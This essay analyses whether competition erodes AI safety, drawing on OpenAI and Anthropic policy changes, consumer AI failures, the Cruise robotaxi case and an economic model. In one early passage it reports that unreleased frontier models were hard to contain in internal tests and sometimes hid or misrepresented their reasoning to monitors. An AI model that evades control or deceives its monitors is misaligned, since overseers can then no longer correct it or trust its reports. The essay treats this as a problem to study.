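OpenAI delayed a ChatGPT feature during its code red, which is a small piece of evidence against the erosion argument. It had planned to introduce an "adult mode" in December 2025, but when it launched GPT-5.2 it postponed this to the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Simo said the company was still working on how to identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

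Adult mode was probably less important than GPT-5.2 for competing with Google. OpenAI also faced several lawsuits and heavy criticism over safety, which made a mistake involving children especially risky. The delay suggests that a firm under pressure can hurry one product while delaying another.

OpenAI also kept its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse on GPT-5.2, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model scored lower than earlier models on one biology test because it refused more questions. The safeguards were already in place for GPT-5.1, so they were not a new precaution, but a company willing to drop anything that made its product less helpful might have relaxed them.

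*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. They also said that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to monitors.

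Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or offer outsiders some of their abilities through products for businesses, science or mathematics.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. This delay is the strongest of these examples because it held up a model's development, not just its sale. But the evidence for it is Anthropic's own statement, and OpenAI's requirements may barely slow its releases.

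Developers also give up less than it seems by withholding a model if they can still use it themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. The companies gained publicity from these results without selling access to the models. Anthropic itself pointed out that keeping a model private doesn't remove the danger. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

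Anthropic and OpenAI were among the leading developers when they held these models back, so their restraint is poor evidence of how an overtaken firm would behave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, leaders slow down first but may race again if their rivals don't slow down too. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The firms' restraint will face a harder test if a competitor releases an equally powerful model. Google once held back a chatbot it considered unready, but opened Bard to the public less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

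## Do public failures and customers restore caution?

A hurried launch does less lasting damage if its failures make the firm more careful. Customers can leave, injured people can sue, journalists can embarrass the company and regulators can stop it. Google, Microsoft and Apple each added an AI feature to a product people already used, and outsiders soon found serious faults in all three features. The companies dealt quickly with the faults that made headlines, but less conspicuous ones remained in 2026.

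### Faults that anyone could see

In May 2024, just over a year after launching Bard, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States. It was competing with chatbots that answer questions directly instead of listing links. Within days, users were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating small rocks. Google then restricted the use of jokes and forum posts as sources. Anyone could recognize these errors, screenshot them and attribute them to Google.

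That same month Microsoft announced Recall, which captures a Windows user's screen every few seconds so the user can search for anything they have seen. The evidence of competitive pressure is weaker in this case. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* (2026) describes Recall as part of a push to run AI on the PC, which is a commercial motive but not a response to a particular rival's launch.

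Security researchers found that Recall kept its record of the user's activity in unencrypted files. Kevin Beaumont called it a "security nightmare", according to AleksandarK's *Microsoft Delays Controversial "Recall" Feature for Windows 11 24H2*. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that could easily extract the whole record, as the technology blogger Voss recounts. By 7 June Microsoft had decided to leave Recall off unless users turned it on, and to add encryption, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024). Days later it pulled the feature from a launch planned for 18 June. In April 2025 it released a rebuilt version that encrypts the captured images and makes users confirm their identity before viewing them.

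Apple's feature for summarizing phone notifications got news stories wrong. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reports that in November 2024 one summary falsely suggested that Israel's prime minister had been arrested. In December another falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. In the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025), Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, blamed "a huge imperative" to be first with new features.

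The BBC complained in December. Apple didn't reply until January, when it offered only to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. After more criticism, it switched them off for news and entertainment apps. They returned in 2025 with iOS 26. In a test version, AppleInsider found a warning in red text that summaries might change a headline's meaning. The summaries seem to have improved, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, but Apple has said little about what it changed.

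Customers did little to restore caution. Researchers exposed Recall before most people could buy a computer that ran it, and the BBC had reason to complain because the false headlines appeared beside its logo. Customers of established firms may also find it hard to leave. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) lists Recall among many complaints about Windows 11, yet Windows 11 has gained market share, probably because Microsoft ended support for Windows 10.

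### What the repairs left in place

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving people false and misleading medical information. One summary listed a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer (eMarketer, *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*). Others gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Seriously ill people could have concluded from these ranges that they were healthy (Edwards, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*).

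Google removed the summaries for certain liver-test searches within about ten days. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that it removed them only for the phrases the newspaper had flagged, and eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* reports that slightly different wording still produced the same summaries. Google replied that its clinicians had found several of the examples factually correct, if lacking in nuance, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (2026). Patient groups welcomed the removals, but the British Liver Trust warned that the underlying problem remained, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

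A patient who skips a follow-up appointment because of a reassuring summary may fall ill a year later and never connect the illness to the summary. Nobody can post a picture of this kind of harm. The newspaper could show that the advice was bad, but not how many people had acted on it.

AI Overviews have probably become more accurate. An analysis of 4,326 searches found that 85% of answers were accurate with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Even at 91%, about 390 answers were wrong. Google objected that some of the test's target answers were wrong, that one AI system had graded another, and that people don't search for the things it asked about. These are reasonable objections to the exact percentages, but they apply to both figures, so they cast less doubt on the improvement.

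Recall's second failure took longer to find. Around the time of its return in 2025, Beaumont observed that nobody had published outside research on it for almost a year and that news articles had simply repeated Microsoft's assurances, as Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* reports. In April 2026 Hagenah released a new tool showing that, although the stored files were encrypted, malicious software without administrator rights could copy the images as they passed through the computer's memory, according to GeekWire (2026).

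Huculak (2026), in *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*, notes that Microsoft doesn't class the fault in Recall as a vulnerability. Microsoft is reconsidering Recall's design, partly because the feature has been less successful than it hoped. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run the current version, so the fault exposes far fewer people than Microsoft's original plans might have.

Apple's summaries are biased in a way that no single reader could notice. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model behind them on 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the person was white, 64% if Black and more than 80% if Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model made up a connection 15% of the time, usually one that fitted a stereotype. A Google model a third of its size did so only 6%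 of the time, so Apple could probably have reduced the problem. The Decoder points out that Apple's feature runs on hundreds of millions of devices.

As the reputation argument predicts, the three companies mostly worked on the kinds of failure that had already embarrassed them. This gives the public some protection, but it depends on outsiders continuing to look for failures after the first scandal.

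### When buyers pay for safety

Customers have more influence when they are businesses that lose money if a model misbehaves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a trip, the agency loses reputation or pays the penalty, while the provider pays nothing.

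The provider first chooses how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains over the fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is:

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The first term, a, is what a sale would cost with a perfectly trained model. The fraction is the extra cost of accidents that better training could prevent. It depends on n, the number of safety training examples from the provider, and k, the number an agency adds from its own records. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to the agency's work. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the agency's own. The parameter b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the effective number of examples halves the extra cost.

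A safer model saves the agencies money, and the provider collects part of the saving through higher fees. This gives it a reason to invest in safety even though it bears none of the cost of accidents. But if bargaining gives it half the saving, it won't spend $6 million on training that saves the agencies $10 million. The agencies would all gain by paying it together to do more, but each negotiates alone.

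Competition gives the agencies another reason to invest. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each trains its model more than would maximize their joint profit. The table shows this for an example where β is 1, the agencies' products are moderately similar (γ = 0.5) and the agencies do the last of the training themselves. The level that would maximize two agencies' joint profit is set at 100.

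| Competing agencies | Level that maximizes their joint profit | Level they choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 115 |
| 5 | 63 | 95 |
| 10 | 38 | 77 |

Competing agencies always choose a higher level than they would if they decided together. But the level falls as more agencies enter, because each one sells less and so gains less from cutting its cost per sale. The level rises with further entry once there are so many buyers that the provider does all the training for them, because the same training then earns the provider fees from more customers. The model therefore shows that competition can be safer than a cartel, but not that a crowded market is safer than a concentrated one.

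Choi and colleagues reached a less hopeful result mainly because their firms decide when to launch, whereas firms in the supply-chain model decide how much to spend on safety. Nobody in the supply-chain model gains by being first. The model also assumes that the extra training never makes the product less useful and that AI doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business. It covers only minor errors, not catastrophes.

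In the supply-chain model, the competition is among the agencies that buy AI, whereas an AI race is among developers. In a brief extension with several rival providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same if switching between providers is difficult. Safety is generally lower if the agencies use an open-weight model, because no provider invests on behalf of them all.

Making the provider liable for accidents has mixed effects on investment. If a law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider recovers the money through higher fees and nobody invests more. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added cost can make the business less profitable and reduce investment.

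The result applies better to a hospital choosing between AI suppliers than to the three consumer features. People who use Google's search don't negotiate a fee that rises with its accuracy, and the BBC wasn't buying summaries from Apple. When accidents harm people in ways that firms never pay for, the best level of safety in the model too may be higher than the level competing firms choose.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

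Fortune (2024) recounts that General Motors (GM), an established carmaker, was losing investors' attention to Tesla and hoped driverless cars would give it an edge. GM bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and put $592 million into it in 2017. Cruise's main competitor in driverless taxis was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. According to Slashdot's summary of The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), insiders said that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had led a culture that put speed before safety. He wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller rival Lyft.

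On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Luu, a software engineer, published notes on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. According to the notes, staff asked that day whether to ground the fleet, and Vogt and the chief operating officer refused to do so. The leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise's car for the initial collision.

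Cruise met several regulators that day and didn't mention the dragging. Its employees said they had tried to play the full video but had connection problems. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

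The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise hadn't intentionally deceived regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

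The federal road safety regulator had already fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Together the two fines came to about a third of 1% of what GM had put into the company in 2017 alone. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more. California suspended it 22 days after the accident because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, Vogt resigned, nearly a dozen other executives left, and the company announced it would lay off almost a quarter of its staff, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

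The harm was about as easy to trace as a harm can be, with one victim, one car and a recording of the whole event. Cruise still left the worst part out of its account to the DMV, and the correction came from an agency that could take its cars off the road. The penalty came too late to make Cruise a more careful robotaxi company, because it never rebuilt the business. Robotaxis may have become safer mainly because a hasty competitor left the market.

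### Waymo under supervision

Waymo faced the same state regulators and remained in business. It reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have over the same distance. Waymo made this comparison itself, but outsiders can check it against the crash reports that federal rules require from robotaxi companies. There is no similar requirement to report how often AI Overviews mislead patients.

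The California DMV can immediately suspend or revoke a robotaxi company's permits when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It can also restrict part of a service without closing the whole business. Google's critics had no such power over its health summaries, and Google chose which ones to remove. Supervision doesn't guarantee caution, though. Cruise had the same regulators as Waymo, and Waymo has issued several safety recalls since 2024. Waymo may also have been careful for other reasons, such as having seen what happened to Cruise.

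### Faults too rare to learn from

According to Luu's notes, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before they injured a pedestrian. If a fault causes an accident once every five million miles on average, a company whose cars drive one million miles has only about an 18% chance of seeing such an accident. Over 100 million miles, it would expect about 20. A small fleet can therefore have a clean record despite a dangerous fault, and the company may discover the fault only after expanding the fleet.

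Companies can learn from such accidents because each one harms few people and the company can then repair the rest of the fleet. Learning from accidents fails for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, if the first public failure might kill thousands. A developer could release several such models without incident and wrongly conclude that it had tested them well enough.

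## Do safety commitments survive competition?

Where companies would learn caution from accidents too late, a company can promise in advance to stop at a certain level of danger, but it must then decide what to do if its rivals don't stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to settle this in their safety frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and gave its competitors as one of the main reasons, though it still promises to maintain the safeguards it already uses.

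### OpenAI's room to adjust

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model with High ability would make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model with Critical ability could create an entirely new route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to halt its development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

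The April 2025 version also has a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must meet four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
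- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and OpenAI would raise that to 1.1% by loosening its own safeguards. OpenAI could fairly call that a small increase. But if five more developers reasoned the same way and each added another 0.1 percentage points, the chance would reach 1.6%.

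Staying more careful than the rival is also an easy condition to meet. If the rival's safeguards stop 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 45% and still be more careful than the rival. The main limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether they have met it, under the oversight of a board committee.

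The requirement to confirm what the rival has done is stricter than the condition in the launch-or-wait game, where a firm may rush merely because it suspects its rival will. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, repeats that the company would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, so a rumour about a competitor's plans shouldn't be enough.

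Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it recommends whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. None of the four conditions applies to that judgment, so OpenAI could take a careless rival's models into account without announcing it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the competitor clause.

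The promise to halt is also less firm than it looks. The competitor clause covers Critical models as well as High ones, so a reckless rival might give OpenAI grounds to relax the halt. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, so the promise could change before it ever applied.

OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it. The new document's passages on which risks OpenAI may accept have no provision for accepting more risk when rivals are careless. They also cover smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands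 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

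From the start, the promise had an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. It might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer posed a serious risk to the world by passing, or being about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

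Anthropic also changed some requirements shortly before or after they became inconvenient. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the same month it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect its models from sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal one. It reasoned that the dangers the standard addressed didn't depend much on such people.

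These explanations are plausible, and there is no sign that Anthropic made either change in response to a rival. But the changes show how easily a company can rewrite a rule that it wrote, interprets and enforces itself.

By early 2026 a more demanding rule in Anthropic's safety policy was close to applying. On 10 February the company announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had done so. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

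Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the old structure: tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that meeting the highest of RAND's security standards for AI models was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

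Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore dropped the pledge because of what competitors might do, whereas OpenAI's clause requires proof of their actions.

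Anthropic also describes its earlier policy as a commitment to make its models acceptably safe whether or not other developers did the same. That overlooks the 2024 exception, which made the pledge conditional on rivals' behaviour even before 2026. But the default was still to pause unless Anthropic had a reason not to.

### Present safeguards and future ones

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This weakened the policy more for some dangers than for others.

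Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards on models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. This promise applies even if a rival is careless. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for the industry, but it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

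The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is much wider for AI that can dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by a powerful state nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if its rivals don't. It promises to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish its findings.

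The new policy therefore left current safeguards largely unchanged, and Anthropic's practices in January and March 2026 might have looked much the same. But it weakened the commitments for more dangerous models, which would apply later, when safety would matter most and probably be most expensive.

Anthropic added new duties in exchange. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, the chief executive can't approve the report without the explicit agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. OpenAI's competitor clause has no equivalent requirement. These procedures make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competition as an excuse,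 but they don't prevent it from going ahead.

### When rivals' behaviour requires a delay

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic made three promises that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The names in the table are descriptive labels, not Anthropic's own.

| Clause | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
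|---|---|---|
| Lead clause | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Matching clause | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
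| Upgrade clause | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The clauses don't cover a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless. The lead clause doesn't apply because the rival is close, and the matching clause doesn't apply because the rival is careless. Yet harm should be greatest in this situation if the erosion argument is right.

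The matching clause stops applying if even one relevant competitor can't show that its models are safe. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to show this, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and companies rarely share that much with rivals.

The clauses still make some sense as a strategy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader slows down while its rival catches up, and keeps pacing only if the rival paces too. Anthropic's clauses are similar in that it waits if it is far ahead, the matching clause applies if careful rivals catch up, and it is free to race if a careless rival catches up. This could encourage rivals to be careful if they believed Anthropic would slow down in return.

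When a company isn't sure how careful a rival is, OpenAI can't use its competitor clause, so its safeguards stay where they are, while Anthropic has no duty to delay because its lead and matching clauses don't apply. Developers usually know little about one another's safety work, so this difference may matter more than anything else in the wording.

Other companies' frameworks also take rivals into account, though less obviously. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already offered the same dangerous help, Meta's model might not count as unique. Meta could then reach the same result as OpenAI's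 clause without having to announce that it had lowered its safeguards.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy several times since version 3.0. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed on Anthropic's policy page as of the page's 2 December update.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. For this second condition, AI doing much of the research must be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

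Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year made AI training nine times more effective, a year at double speed would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate, since they might still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed. The company's August risk report put the acceleration in its AI development at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about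 twice as fast as a year before (AP, 2026).

Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had published a system card concluding that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

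Anthropic declared the threshold met even after revising the definition in April and again in July. Because the figures were approaching two at the time, the revisions might look like attempts to avoid meeting it.

The declaration probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic's policy treats a model as highly capable if it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had not concluded that any released model did. The lead clause also covers a model that Anthropic will develop "imminently", so the forecast may satisfy that part. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. That evidence is hard to imagine, since Mills reported the same month that OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones.

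The matching clause would require strong evidence that OpenAI and every other relevant competitor could contain the danger. Mills found that many employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. The upgrade clause doesn't depend on the threshold, so the declaration didn't affect it.

The threshold does bring into effect Anthropic's plan for itself, which covers the security research, the central records, the examinations of its models and the published findings. Anthropic had already completed one part of the plan. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on 6 October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months before its target date. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses. The company compared the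 two on its filters for biological weapons, so the result is little evidence about other dangers.

If a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information important for judging the risk, an outside expert must also review it. This could become a useful check. Anthropic has already withheld some of its forecasts from the public because it said they could help other developers move faster. Its filing also didn't identify the future models it referred to or state how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic considers the threshold met but can't properly assess why. Competition has directly reduced disclosure in this case, and the withholding is difficult to criticize because publishing the evidence might speed up the race.

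### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Karnofsky doubts that one company pausing alone would achieve much. He also defends version 3.0 on the grounds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit a danger.

Anthropic's declaration in November gives that second argument some support. The company said it had met one of its most serious thresholds, based on a forecast, before any released model had clearly crossed it. It might well have hesitated if the declaration had meant an automatic pause. But it made the declaration in a document for investors, and hiding a known risk from investors can get a company into legal trouble. Securities law may therefore explain its candor more than its new safety policy does.

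A safety commitment that becomes easier to keep honestly can also become less useful. If it doesn't require a company to act on its own warnings, the company will probably issue them more readily. People may be better informed as a result, but they will be safer only if somebody acts on the warnings.

Some critics object more to the change than to the new rules. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone who had joined the company because of the pledge to pause, for example, couldn't take back the years spent making its models more powerful. Anthropic could reply that it had always called the policy a living document and included exceptions in it. That answers the charge of deception better than the charge of unreliability. If companies can withdraw a commitment when it starts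 to look burdensome, outsiders should give them less credit for making it.

Repeatedly revising safety promises could also weaken the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way he thinks this race works. When a new recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could therefore spread a safety norm even where customers can't judge the danger. But recruits have to believe the practice will last, and they have less reason to believe this if the company keeps revising its promises.

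Williams and Freund's assessment includes evidence on both sides of whether safety commitments survive competition. The voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws, so their effects outlasted their original wording. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which would have been its most burdensome, before it was ever tested. The laws preserved the practice of publishing a framework, which most leading developers had already adopted, but not the duty to pause.

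People objected when Anthropic dropped its pledge. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. So people still expected a developer to be willing to stop, although nothing Anthropic had signed backed that expectation any longer.

Anthropic's legal structure limits investors' power to push it towards weaker safety promises. According to its *S-1/A-2*, the amended filing of 10 November, a company run by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside shareholders can't simply outvote them to demand faster releases. But the same structure leaves a small group free to change course. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy propose changes to it, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and nobody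 outside the company can veto them.

### A pause that no clause required

In October 2026 Anthropic's founders seemed to have ruled out slowing down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original filing that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not act on its other pacing proposals until the whole industry joined in. He also thought the company was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

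A month later Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. None of the three competitor clauses clearly required this. Anthropic had made explicit in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause for any reason, and this decision showed that it was prepared to do so.

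The pause is narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered development as well as deployment. Anthropic has now stopped only general release, so it can still train models and use them for its own research. These activities account for much of the danger and much of the commercial advantage. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

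It is also too early to know how long the pause will last. Anthropic can end it without breaking a promise, and a competitor's next launch may give it a reason to. Even so, the episode makes it harder to judge a company's restraint by its written commitments. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without ever having acted on it, and nine months later it paused part of its business although no commitment required it.

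Amodei presented the company's recent measures, which are still voluntary, as first steps towards a law, and he hopes to make them formal over time. He wants the law to cover risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development.

### Promises made together

If only one company promises to be careful, it may lose business to its rivals. A joint promise could avoid this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its name is broader than it sounds because the administration told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as its term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

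In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to deadlines for their safety commitments. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, so a company can miss a deadline without breaking the law.

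Amodei writes that Anthropic committed on its own to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has started working with them, and the Accord then advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry. This is roughly how a race to the top should work, although it needed a government's help.

A joint public promise can make firms willing to wait in the launch-or-wait game. Each firm got 10 if both waited and 6 if both launched, while a firm that launched alone got 12 and left its rival with 3, so launching was the better choice whatever the rival did. Suppose both firms have publicly promised to wait, and a firm that breaks the promise alone loses 4 through embarrassment. Launching alone then yields 8, less than the 10 from waiting together, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too.

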